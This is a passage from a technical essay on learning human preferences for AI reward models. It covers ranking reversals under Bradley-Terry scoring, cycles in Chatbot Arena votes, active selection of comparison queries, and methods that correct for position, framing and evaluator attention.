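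The reversal does not depend on the approximation. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, 60% of evaluators choose $A$ over $B$, 60% choose $A$ over $C$, and 88% choose $B$ over $C$. Solving the exact equations gives scores of about 0.98 for $A$ and 1.11 for $B$, so the reward model predicts that only 47% will choose $A$ over $B$. If 100 evaluators judge each pair, $A$ wins 120 times and $B$ wins 128 times. When all pairs are equally common, the Bradley–Terry ranking follows these totals, so $B$ ranks above $A$ because it wins more often against $C$, even though most evaluators choose $A$ over $B$.

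The arithmetic was known before anyone connected it with attention. In *On the Limitations of Elo*, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) studied chess-style ratings for three players. The first narrowly beats both of the others, and the second beats the third by a wide margin. For a wide range of win rates, the second player gets the highest rating. In a game, this is a quirk of the rating formula, since the margins reflect real differences in performance. Xing shows that differences in how noticeable things are can also create such margins, so an answer may score highly because its rival is obviously bad.

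### The choice of pairs changes the answer

Because the projection is weighted, the scores depend on how often the developer collected each pair. If $A$ and $B$ are compared three times as often as each of the other pairs, the same calculation gives $r_A = 22\varepsilon/7$ and $r_B = 20\varepsilon/7$, so $A$ ranks first again even though no evaluator's preferences have changed. The order changes when $A$ and $B$ are compared more than twice as often as each of the other pairs.

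Pukdee and colleagues establish the dependence without assuming that choices are close to even. They show that Bradley–Terry training minimizes the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted choice rates, weighting each pair by how often it appears. If some set of scores fits every pair, the weights do not matter with enough data. Otherwise, training gives priority to matching the choice rates of frequent pairs, even when this worsens the fit for rare ones.

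Sampling can matter in the same way when the misfit has other causes. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a language model on comparison labels without a separate reward model. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) tests it on three answers with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, using a model whose single adjustable parameter cannot represent those rewards. After training on 10 comparisons of each pair, the model gives the best answer the highest probability, 48%. After training on 50 comparisons of the two worse answers and 5 of each other pair, it gives the best answer the lowest probability, 21%. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example with users of different tastes in which, even with unlimited data, raising a third answer's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two.

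### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing looked for cycles in real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The items are the language models rather than single answers, so many models are compared with each other and the comparisons form loops. The dataset had 57,477 votes on 64 models. Xing dropped ties (31% of the votes) and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, then kept the largest connected group, which had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

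The measure comes from *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008), which splits any set of pairwise preferences into a part that scores can represent and a cyclic part that they cannot. The paper proposes reporting the size of the cyclic part alongside any ranking as a "certificate of reliability". The cyclic share is the fraction of the squared log odds, weighted by how often each pair appears, that remains after fitting the best scores. It is 31% in the three-answer example.

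Chance produces some cycles, because the choice rates in a finite sample differ from the true rates. Xing therefore fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, used it to simulate 2,000 sets of votes with the same number of votes for each pair, and measured the cyclic share in each set. The simulated average was 2.5%, and 95% of the simulations fell below 3.5%. The real votes had a cyclic share of 4.2%, and chance would produce a share at least that high less than 1% of the time ($p = 0.008$).

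That is good evidence against a single score per model, but weak evidence that uneven attention is the reason. The votes come from many people and prompts, and pooled votes can form cycles even if each person ranks consistently. Jiang and colleagues add that one person judging by several criteria can also produce cycles. When Xing separated the votes by topic, the excess was largest for coding, with a cyclic share of 8.1% against 4.5% expected from noise, but even this could be chance ($p = 0.088$). Mathematical prompts showed no excess, although errors in mathematics are often hard to notice.

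The result weakened to $p = 0.06$ when Xing counted each tie as half a win for each model, and it disappeared when the analysis also included pairs with few votes. In any case, the practical loss is small. Using the best scores instead of the observed choice rates loses 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, or about 0.0013 bits after allowing for noise, compared with about 0.06 bits in the three-answer example with $\varepsilon = 0.4$.

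Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, also rejected the Bradley–Terry model, using a larger set of Arena votes covering 129 language models ($p = 0.001$). The model still predicted well. Elo, which gives each language model one running score, predicted the next vote slightly better than a method that tracked every pair's win rate separately.

In 1.8 million votes, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026, *Similar Models, Broken Odds*) found that preferences between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as strong, in log odds, as the scores of unrelated models would imply. For two sizes from one generation, the figure was 1.26. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Bakshi and colleagues see this as evidence against the attention account, which they take to predict weaker preferences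 between models that are hard to tell apart.

The objection counts against the idea that similar answers always get less attention, but Xing's equation doesn't assume this. Like the equation Bakshi and colleagues fit, it multiplies the gap by a factor for each kind of pair. Two answers that share most of their wording may be easier to compare because the few differences stand out. Visitors also voted for a tie more often when comparing versions of one model (44% of votes) than when comparing unrelated models (35%), so some of them may have seen no difference while others saw it clearly.

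Correcting for family resemblance moved no model more than three places on the leaderboard and did not change the order of any two related models. The reversal in Xing's example is therefore possible in theory but does not appear to be a serious problem for Arena's rankings. It could be a bigger problem for reward models, because they score individual answers. A model's Arena score averages over thousands of prompts, so one dangerous recommendation about ibuprofen hardly affects it, but that recommendation may be the only thing that matters when scoring a single answer. We cannot tell from the Arena votes whether reward models are affected more, because nobody measured the deliberative value of the answers.

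### Modeling pairs instead of scores

If single scores cause the reversal, a developer can instead use a general preference model, which gives each answer several numbers. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds on models of this kind. In the simplest version, which Bertrand and colleagues analyze for games, each answer has two numbers, $u$ and $v$, and the log odds of choosing $i$ over $j$ are $u_i v_j - v_i u_j$. Giving $A$ the numbers $(0.2, -0.4)$, $B$ the numbers $(1, 0)$ and $C$ the numbers $(0, 2)$ exactly reproduces the log odds of 0.4 for $A$ over $B$, 0.4 for $A$ over $C$ and 2 for $B$ over $C$.

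Without a single score, training needs a different goal. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a model that reads both answers and predicts the probability $\mathcal{P}$ that a person will prefer one to the other. They then look for a policy $\pi$ that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi').$$

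This is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two language models compete to produce the preferred answer. If 60% of evaluators prefer $A$ to $B$, 60% prefer $B$ to $C$ and 60% prefer $C$ to $A$, each model gives each answer a third of the time at equilibrium.

Nash learning corrects the reversal in Xing's example. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) show in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that if a majority prefers one answer to every alternative, the equilibrium is always to give that answer, which here is $A$. They also prove that some set of scores agrees with every majority unless the majorities form a cycle. Having no such cycle is a weaker requirement than passing the cycle test, because it depends only on which answer wins each comparison, not on the margin. In Xing's example, the scores 2, 1 and 0 agree with every majority, but Bradley–Terry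 training does not find them.

The method also depends less on how pairs are sampled. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the predicted choice rate for one pair does not depend on how often other pairs appear. Munos and colleagues tried Nash learning on summarization, using a large language model as the judge. It chose summaries from their best version over those from standard RLHF about 60% of the time, though they caution that the experiment was not designed to show which approach is better. On Arena votes, Bakshi and colleagues found that general preference models predicted new votes barely better than plain scores did.

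For deliberative values, the benefit depends on the defaults. Without defaults, majorities favor the better answer, so an answer that beats all the others is the best. But if fluency leads 60% of evaluators to choose the dangerous answer about warfarin, which recommends ibuprofen, a preference model will learn that 60% accurately, and the equilibrium between the two answers is to recommend ibuprofen every time. Xing also distinguishes learning the observed choice rates, including any cycles, from learning the differences in value behind them.

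### Planning for the worst case

A developer can instead accept that many explanations fit the data and choose an action that does tolerably well under all of them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the set of rewards consistent with the feedback the feasible set, $\mathcal{R}$. Most existing methods in effect pick one member of this set arbitrarily and act as if it were the truth. Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the option $x$ whose largest possible loss is smallest:

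$$\arg\min_{x}\,\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\,\mathcal{L}(r, x),$$

where $\mathcal{L}(r,x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ if $r$ is the true reward.

Labels can narrow the possible values of $A$ enough to support a decision without determining exactly how good $A$ is. In the earlier choice between producing $B$ for certain and gambling on $A$ or $C$, the gamble was worth 0.3 points less than $B$ if attention to $A$ and $B$ was 1, and 1.5 points more if it was 0.1. Suppose the developer knows only that attention lay somewhere in that range. A developer who must choose one option should then gamble, because gambling could lose at most 0.3 points, while producing $B$ could lose as much as 1.5.

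The guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the feasible set. If the developer builds that set by requiring rewards to match every choice rate through the Bradley–Terry formula, the set is empty in Xing's three-answer example, because no scores pass the cycle test. If the developer allows attention to vary, the set includes the true values, but if defaults are also unrestricted, it includes every other assignment of values too.

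Choosing either answer in the warfarin pair then risks a loss of up to 4 points, because evaluators are evenly split and the gap could be as large as 4 points in either direction. Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest achievable worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for a given purpose. When it is too high, they write, the developer must collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

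## Choosing which comparisons to ask

A developer collecting more feedback can choose which pairs of answers evaluators compare. Most pairs provide little new information. For example, the developer already knows that nearly everyone will pick a clear answer over gibberish. Active learning methods use evaluators' earlier choices to look for more informative pairs. These methods can recover values that a passive dataset leaves undetermined, but only if evaluators act on those values when they compare answers.

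### The query loop

Most methods describe each answer by a list of features $\phi$ and assume its score is a weighted sum of them, $w \cdot \phi$. Learning the reward function then means learning the weights $w$. In practice the features are often thousands of numbers taken from inside a language model, but two features, safety and fluency, are enough to show how the methods work.

The developer starts with a probability distribution over possible weights and repeats four steps:

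1. Assemble some candidate pairs.
2. Score each pair by how much an evaluator's choice is likely to teach about the weights.
3. Ask an evaluator about the pair with the highest score.
4. Update the distribution with Bayes' rule.

Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, used loops of this kind to teach robots what people want, in settings from driving simulations to leg exoskeletons. Each comparison gives little information and human time is scarce, so it is important not to waste questions. A similar loop can choose open-ended questions in an interview.

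The main difference between methods is the score in step 2. A common choice is the mutual information between the evaluator's choice $y$ and the weights:

$$I(y; w) = H(y) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(y \mid w)\big].$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. The first term is how unpredictable the choice is now, and the second is how unpredictable it would still be if the developer knew the weights. The difference is how much the developer can learn about the weights from the choice.

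Suppose the developer thinks evaluators are equally likely to care only about safety (a weight of 2 on safety and 0 on fluency) or only about fluency (weights of 0 and 2). Each feature is either 0 or 1.

| Query | First answer chosen, if only safety matters | First answer chosen, if only fluency matters | Mutual information | Volume removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and fluent, or dangerous and plain | 88% | 88% | 0 bits | 0.12 |
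| Safe and plain, or dangerous and fluent | 88% | 12% | 0.47 bits | 0.50 |
| Two answers alike in both features | 50% | 50% | 0 bits | 0.50 |

The second query is more informative than the first. The first cannot distinguish the hypotheses, because both predict the same result. After one reply to the second, the developer can be 88% sure which hypothesis is right.

Volume removal, another rule that Bıyık studies, scores a pair by the share of the distribution that the developer is sure to discard whichever answer the evaluator picks. If evaluators never made mistakes, the highest-scoring pairs would cut the set of possible weights in half. When choices are noisy, the basic version of the rule can favor uninformative queries, such as the third query. Both hypotheses lose half their probability whatever the evaluator picks, so the query gets the highest possible score even though the odds between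 the hypotheses do not change. Mutual information avoids this problem by subtracting the expected noise.

D-optimal design comes from the statistics of experiments and is usually applied to a whole batch of queries $\mathcal{Q}$. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the developer adds up the Fisher information of the queries and maximizes the logarithm of the determinant:

$$\max_{\mathcal{Q}}\ \log\det \sum_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} p_q(1-p_q)\,\Delta\phi_q\,\Delta\phi_q^{\top},$$

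where $\Delta\phi_q$ is the difference in features between the two answers and $p_q$ is the predicted choice rate. The determinant is zero if some combination of weights remains completely unconstrained. Ten labels for the first query in the table constrain only the sum of the two weights, so the determinant is zero, and an eleventh label leaves it there. If the developer's current estimate is 1 for both weights, a single label for the second query raises the determinant to about 1.05. The calculation depends on that current estimate, and Liu and colleagues caution that nobody has fully studied how well such local approximations work for reward models built on deep networks.

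### Separating features that usually occur together

A passive dataset may contain nothing like the second query, because good writers often know their subject and safe answers may therefore also tend to be fluent. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) assume that the weights are not negative and add up to 1, and at first that evaluators never make mistakes. Under these assumptions, a developer with passive data can efficiently learn to predict choices on new pairs from the same source. But for many sources of data, no algorithm can learn the weights themselves from any finite number of labels.

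The proof uses a source of comparisons in which one option is better on every feature. Everyone chooses that option whatever their weights, so someone who cares only about safety gives the same labels as someone who cares only about fluency. The developer can therefore predict every label from this source without knowing anything about how people trade safety against fluency. This becomes a problem once training pushes a language model toward answers unlike those in the dataset, such as fluent answers that give dangerous advice.

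A developer who can choose the pairs can find an evaluator's weights by bisection. Let safety have weight $w$ and fluency $1-w$. The developer first offers one answer that is safer by some amount and another that is more fluent by the same amount. An evaluator who picks the safer answer must have $w > 0.5$. In the next pair, the advantage in safety is only a third as large as the advantage in fluency, so picking the safer answer means $w > 0.75$. Each reply halves the remaining range, and ten replies narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. With $m$ features and a tolerated error of $\varepsilon$, Ge and colleagues' method needs on the order of $m \log(\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon)$ questions. For 4,096 features, the size of the representation in a small language model, and an error of 0.01, that is roughly 50,000 questions. The developer must also be able to produce answers with any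 combination of features, which is easier for numbers in a table than for medical advice.

The gap between passive and active learning is narrower if evaluators' mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model. The mistakes then carry information, as in the results of Skalse and colleagues, so passive data can determine the weights as long as the pairs vary enough in every direction.

Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, tested what language models infer when a user's choices have more than one explanation. They showed a model 5, 20 or 40 choices by a user who always preferred, for example, an AI assistant that avoids harm and writes formally to one that promotes justice and writes informally. These choices fit a preference for avoiding harm and a preference for formal writing equally well. The model then had to predict whether the user would choose an assistant that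 avoids harm but writes informally or one that promotes justice but writes formally. An active learner would have asked the user this question.

Across nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 70B, the prediction followed the value 30% of the time on average. Every model scored below 50%. The number of examples made almost no difference, as expected if more of them only repeat the same confounded pattern. Telling the models to generalize the deeper value raised the average to 33%, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

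Newer models may do better, and Ashkinaze and colleagues grant that predicting the value is not always the reasonable choice. They also tested learning from examples in a prompt, without further training. But a better model's prediction about this particular user would still be a guess. One choice by the user between the separated options would be better evidence than forty more confounded choices.

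### A limit on every choice of questions

Varying features separately does not reveal whether a feature's weight reflects how much evaluators value it or how much they notice it. Suppose that after full consideration evaluators would give safety a weight of 0.8 and fluency 0.2, but that in a quick comparison they notice only a quarter of any difference in safety. Their choices then reflect a weight of 0.2 on each feature, so they split evenly on the first bisection question, which sets safety against an equal amount of fluency.

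Ge and colleagues handle noisy replies by repeating each question and taking the majority answer. If there is no clear majority, their algorithm treats the weights as close to the dividing line and stops searching in that direction. Here it would report that safety and fluency matter equally. Answers to further questions would support this mistake, because equal weights predict all the choices correctly. The algorithm's guarantee still holds, but only for the weights behind the choices, which differ from the deliberative weights.

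The non-identification result from Xing already applies to any finite set of pairs, so careful selection cannot get around it. Xing's Theorem 1 adds a limit that holds even when the developer knows how attentive evaluators are. Suppose that one of $M$ reward functions is correct and that all are equally likely beforehand. For question $t$, let $d_t$ be an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label distributions that any two of these functions predict, given everything asked and answered so far. Then, for any method of choosing questions and any way of analyzing the replies,

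$$P(\text{wrong function}) \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n} d_t + \log 2}{\log M}.$$

Picking one function out of $M$ takes about $\log M$ units of information, and question $t$ can supply at most $d_t$. When attention is low, $d_t$ is proportional to $\beta_t^2$.

If there are 1,024 candidate reward functions, and each puts the value gap in any pair at either $+1$ or $-1$, perfect replies to ten well-chosen questions could identify the right one. For an error of at most 10%, the theorem requires at least 12 replies if $\beta = 1$ and at least 1,110 if $\beta = 0.1$. A well-chosen order of questions can avoid asking what the developer already knows, but it can raise the limit on the information each reply provides only by finding pairs with larger value gaps or pairs that people compare more attentively.

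### The attraction of near-even splits

Some selection rules deliberately seek out pairs that seem close. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, start from the idea that near-ties are the most ambiguous pairs and therefore worth asking about. Their aim is to predict which answer wins in every pair, and they argue that standard designs waste labels by reducing uncertainty everywhere. If the confidence interval for a score difference runs from 2 to 6, it is wide, but the winner is already clear. An interval from −0.5 to 1 is narrower and leaves the winner in doubt. Their simple rule therefore picks the pair with the largest value of

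$$\text{interval half-width} - |\text{estimated difference}|.$$

Zhao and Jun's method can need far fewer labels than a standard rule that always selects the comparison where uncertainty is greatest. One of their examples has $d$ unrelated comparisons, all with a difference of 1 except for a close one with a difference of $\epsilon$. The standard rule needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels, while theirs needs $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. For 100 comparisons and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also report better results than existing methods on real preference data.

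The analysis assumes that the score difference alone determines the choice rate. If attention also varies, a near-tie with a gap of 0.1 and full attention ($\beta = 1$) produces the same log odds as a gap of 4 hidden by low attention ($\beta = 0.025$), so the rule will request the same large number of labels for both.

Defaults can also make the rule stop too soon. If 60% of evaluators favor the dangerous answer about warfarin, the interval narrows until it excludes zero on the wrong side, and the rule then stops selecting the pair.

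Selection also changes how often each pair appears, and therefore what a Bradley–Terry model learns. In Xing's three-answer example, equal sampling wrongly ranks $B$ above $A$. The same approximation gives the correct order if the developer asks about each close pair ($A$ with $B$, and $A$ with $C$) more than three times as often as about $B$ with $C$. A rule that favors close pairs could therefore correct this ranking by accident, while one that favors clear differences would make the reversal worse by collecting more comparisons of $B$ with $C$.

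### Choosing the evaluator

Choosing who answers is different because it can change $\beta$. A pharmacist, for example, will see the problem with taking ibuprofen and warfarin together at once. Liu and colleagues describe methods that give each evaluator $j$ a separate multiplier $\beta_j$, so that the log odds are $\beta_j$ times the difference in reward. These methods then choose the pair and the evaluator together. Some versions let $\beta_j$ depend on the topic, since the same person may be reliable on cooking and unreliable on drug interactions.

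People's sensitivity can differ a great deal even on simple tasks. Xing analyzed data from 25 participants who repeatedly judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The correct answer was known, and the slope linking the true gap to the log odds ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across participants. Information about a small gap grows with the square of the slope, so one reply from the most sensitive participant gave about as much information as 36 from the least sensitive.

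Suppose the developer knows that one answer in the warfarin pair is better by 4 points but not which one. A pharmacist with $\beta = 1$ provides 0.87 bits per label, and a layperson with $\beta = 0.25$ and no default provides 0.16. The pharmacist's label is between five and six times as informative, so if it costs ten times as much, the developer would do better to hire laypeople, unless fluency biases them toward the dangerous answer.

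The developer also needs to know who the experts are. If each person's $\beta_j$ is the same for all pairs and there are no defaults, the labels reveal the ratios between people's $\beta_j$, because one evaluator's log odds will be a fixed multiple of another's. But a method that judges reliability by agreement with the majority can rate an expert as unreliable, for example when nine laypeople choose the fluent answer and one pharmacist chooses the plain one. Qualifications, or test questions with established answers, provide evidence of expertise that does not depend on the majority. The developer could then use active learning to send experts the pairs on which ordinary evaluators remain split after many labels.

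### Does selection beat random pairs?

Recent experiments give conflicting results on how much selecting comparisons helps in training language models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, trained in rounds with DPO. In each round, the current model wrote several answers to each prompt, an AI judge compared some of them, and the model trained on the results. The active method kept the prompts on which the model's answers were most unpredictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in the model's own implied reward. It had no consistent advantage over choosing pairs at random, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

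Selection did help in one fragile case. Under one judge, Gemma-2B's average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points when the model trained on random pairs, but held steady when the pairs were actively selected. The random-pair average combines runs that collapsed with runs that did not. Oh and colleagues suggest that a capable model's own answers are informative enough for random pairs to work well. They tested only one selection rule and leave open whether larger models behave the same way.

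*ActiveUltraFeedback* reports much larger gains. It draws answers from 30 language models of varying quality, predicts each answer's reward and how uncertain that prediction is, and then chooses a pair for the AI judge. The table shows gains over the starting model. The fine-tuned language model's gain is averaged over four tests, and the reward model's gain is measured on a separate benchmark.

| Rule for choosing the pair | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
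|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two answers that may be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One likely best and one likely worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible difference | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always the same large and small model | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Two rules that select for large differences did well for both fine-tuning and reward modeling. With 5,000 to 10,000 pairs, they produced better fine-tuned models than 60,000 random pairs. Selecting for uncertainty was worse than choosing at random for fine-tuning, and its small advantage for reward modeling fell within the range that the paper treats as noise. The last rule uses no judge and counts the large model's answer as better. It produced the best fine-tuned model and the worst reward model.

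Differences in the pool of answers probably explain part of the disagreement. Thirty models of different sizes produce many pairs with a large gap in quality, while several answers from a single model may be so alike that it matters little which pairs are selected. *ActiveUltraFeedback* also spends less on judgments and more on generating answers than ordinary data collection does, so it is worth using mainly when judgments are the expensive part, as they are with human experts.

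Neither experiment used human evaluators, so neither can show whether selecting comparisons reveals hidden differences. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because the successful rules favor pairs that the current reward model already scores far apart. If the reward model has learned equal scores for the two warfarin answers, such a rule would be unlikely to pick them.

### Moral preferences

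In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) question the assumptions behind active learning. Their main example is deciding which of two patients should receive a kidney, given facts such as how long each has waited and how many years of life each would gain. They simulated people who answered up to 50 such questions and compared choosing questions at random with two active methods, one based on mutual information.

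People may form their preferences while answering. In an earlier kidney study with ten daily sessions, many participants changed how much weight they gave each fact from session to session. Active methods are vulnerable to such changes because they choose each question based on earlier replies. In simulations where preferences depended on five features and changed early, the mutual-information method soon recovered and did better than random questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse.

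The formula may also be wrong. A weighted sum cannot express the view that dependents matter more if the patient is young, or a rule that applies only above a certain age. Keswani and colleagues found that active learning kept its advantage when a few such interactions were missing from the model, but lost it as the mismatch grew. The same happened when people relied on facts the model did not include. The warfarin case could fail the same way if the developer's list of features leaves out drug interactions.

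The remaining objection is that people's answers are noisy. In one set of simulations, people calculated the value of each option correctly and then made a random error, so they were least consistent when the options were close. The mutual-information method still beat random questions, even with a lot of noise. In another set, people's weights varied each time they answered, and the advantage nearly vanished. A developer can check for each kind of noise by asking the same person the same question again. With random errors, answers become more consistent as the differences between the patients grow. With varying weights, doubling every difference doubles both the average gap in value between the patients and the variation in that gap, so people change their answers just as often.

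## Repeating, reordering and rewording the question

A developer can learn more from an existing pair of answers by repeating the question, rewording it, swapping the order of the answers, or mixing in pairs with a known value gap. Each method varies one part of the situation and keeps the rest fixed, so the developer can attribute any change in people's choices to that part.

### Swapping positions

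Suppose evaluators see two answers side by side, and 70% choose answer $A$ when it is on the left but only 50% when it is on the right. Let $p$ be the push toward whichever answer is on the left, and suppose there is no other default. The log odds of choosing $A$ are then

$$\ell_{\text{left}} = \beta\Delta + p, \qquad \ell_{\text{right}} = \beta\Delta - p.$$

The observed log odds are 0.85 in one order and 0 in the other. Their average, 0.42, estimates $\beta\Delta$, and half their difference, also 0.42, estimates the position effect. This assumes that evaluators pay the same attention in both orders and that the left side is equally attractive in each.

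Randomizing the order without recording it works less well. In this example, the mixture of orders gives 60%, or log odds of 0.41, which is nearly right. But if $\beta\Delta = 1$ and $p = 2$, evaluators choose $A$ 95% of the time when it is on the left and 27% when it is on the right. The average is 61%, or log odds of 0.45. The majority still favors the better answer, but a reward model would learn less than half the difference.

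In the data that *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) examines, people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time, while the AI judge Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. Position effects can cancel out, so an even average does not rule them out. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports a study in which an AI judge had almost no overall position bias, yet swapping the answers changed its choice in 8.5% of pairs. Repeating 493 requests without swapping the answers changed only 1.4% of the winners. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), when judges had to pick a winner, swapping reversed 24% to 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge.

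Swapping the positions of two answers does not remove a preference for a certain format, because the format moves with the answer. Human evaluators in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) chose the longer answer in 60.2% of comparisons. Swapping cannot show whether they valued the extra content or were impressed by length alone.

A developer could instead swap the styles. In the warfarin example, evaluators split evenly because the plain answer's attended advantage ($\beta\Delta = 0.25 \times 4 = 1$) cancels a push of 1 toward fluent writing. If the developer rewrites the paracetamol answer fluently and the ibuprofen answer plainly, the two effects add up to log odds of 2, and 88% of evaluators choose paracetamol. Averaging the log odds of 0 and 2 gives 1, which is $\beta\Delta$ without the style effect. However, unlike an answer's position on the screen, style may be part of what makes the answer good, since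 a patient has to understand the advice.

Even a perfect set of swaps leaves $\beta$ multiplied by $\Delta$, so it cannot tell a small gap from a hidden difference.

### Pairs with a known value gap

If the developer knows the value gap for some pairs, they can calculate $\beta$ from evaluators' choices on those pairs. Suppose the gap is 2 points and, after correcting for position and style, the log odds of choosing the better answer are 0.5. Then $\beta$ is 0.5/2 = 0.25. For the warfarin pair, $\beta$ times the gap is 1, so dividing by 0.25 gives the correct gap of 4 points.

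Across 31,854 comparisons in the tilted-bar task that Xing analyzed, the log odds of a correct choice rose by about 1.14 for each step in the gap.

The method assumes that evaluators are as attentive to the unknown pairs as to the known ones. This is reasonable when every pair shows two bars, but not when some differences are hidden. Developers tend to know the right answer when the difference is easy to see, so the method underestimates differences more the harder they are to notice. If the known pairs contain obvious mistakes, for example, evaluators might have a $\beta$ of 1 on them, and the developer would then estimate the warfarin gap as 1 instead of 4.

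A developer can make the known pairs more realistic by taking answers that experts have checked and adding a dangerous drug combination to some of them. Evaluators' choices on these pairs would show how attentive they are to drug interactions, but not to kinds of error the developer hasn't thought of. The developer also needs a number for each known gap, but pharmacists may agree that one answer is safer without agreeing that it is safer by 4 points.

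### People who choose the same way in every frame

Economists face a similar problem when something irrelevant, which they call a frame, affects people's choices. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, give the example of a company that asks customers for permission to use their data. 40% of customers give permission when they have to opt in, compared with 65% when they have to opt out. Goldin and Reck show how to estimate what some of these customers prefer, even if each customer faces only one version of the question.

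Goldin and Reck assume that the frame does not change what people prefer, that customers see one version or the other by chance, and that the frame never pushes anyone away from the default. The 40% who opt in would then also give permission under the opt-out policy, and the 35% who opt out would also refuse under the opt-in policy. The remaining 25% follow whichever default the company sets. Their main assumption about behavior is that people who choose the same option under both frames really prefer it. So among the 75% who choose consistently, $40/75$, or 53%, prefer to share their data.

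In general, let $q_1$ be the share who choose $A$ when the frame favors it and $q_0$ the share when the frame favors the alternative. Among consistent choosers, the share who prefer $A$ is

$$\frac{q_0}{q_0 + (1-q_1)}.$$

For the pair of answers above, with choice rates of 70% and 50%, this gives 62.5%, because half of the evaluators always choose $A$, 30% always choose $B$, and 20% choose whichever is on the left. The same two rates also fit the log-odds model, in which position shifts every evaluator's probability a little. If that model is right, an evaluator will sometimes choose the right-hand answer in both orders by chance, which violates the assumption that nobody moves against the frame. Goldin and Reck prove that ignoring such people biases the estimate toward 50%, so the true share of consistent choosers who prefer $A$ would be at least 62.5%.

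We can't tell from the choices what the other 20% prefer, so the share of evaluators who prefer $A$ could be anywhere from 50%, if none of them do, to 70%, if all of them do. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about how sensitivity to the frame is related to preference. The simplest is that they are unrelated, but Goldin and Reck found evidence against it in data from a large American employer. There, 49.1% of new employees joined the pension plan when they had to opt in, and 85.9% stayed in it when they had to opt out. Of the 63.2% who chose consistently, 77.7% preferred to join. But demographic groups with more consistent choosers also had more people who preferred to join, so the inconsistent employees were probably less likely to want the plan.

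Goldin and Reck estimated the preferences of these inconsistent employees in two ways. When they assumed that these employees had the same preferences as consistent employees of the same age, sex, race and pay, they estimated that about 71% preferred to join. When they instead assumed that people override the default only when enough is at stake for them, the estimate was 56%. For all employees together, the two estimates are 75% and 69%.

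A researcher could also vary how susceptible people are to the frame, for instance by changing the time pressure. In a made-up extension of the privacy example, the share of customers who choose consistently rises from 75% to 95%, and the share who always give permission rises from 40% to 45%. So a quarter of the newly consistent customers prefer to share their data, compared with 53% of those who were consistent from the start. This comparison is valid only if the change in conditions affects people's consistency and not their preferences.

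All of these estimates fail if a bias acts in every frame. Goldin and Reck's example is an employee who stays out of the pension plan under both policies because she gives too much weight to the present. Similarly, an evaluator who has never heard of the interaction between warfarin and ibuprofen may choose the ibuprofen answer whichever side of the screen it appears on, and the method would count her as preferring it. Even when the assumptions hold, the method estimates only the share of people who prefer an answer, not how much better the answer is.

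### Asking the same person again

Suppose 60% of evaluators choose $A$ over $B$. Perhaps 60% would always choose $A$ and the rest would always choose $B$, or perhaps each evaluator has a 60% chance of choosing $A$ each time. These cases look the same in a dataset where each person judges the pair once, but they differ when the question is repeated. In the first case, everyone gives the same answer again. In the second, the chance that a person's two answers match is $0.6^2 + 0.4^2$, or 52%.

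In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeated questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, sometimes with the patients on opposite sides and their details in a different order. Individuals departed from their usual answer about 1% of the time when nearly everyone agreed on a case, and about 10% to 18% of the time in controversial cases. In the larger study, 47 of the 52 participants analyzed changed their answer to a repeated question at least once.

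In that study, people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. Their answers were also less stable when the two patients seemed nearly equal by the priorities that Boerstler and colleagues inferred from their other choices. That suggests many of these cases were near-ties. However, those priorities also reflect what people noticed, so some of the pairs could have had hidden differences.

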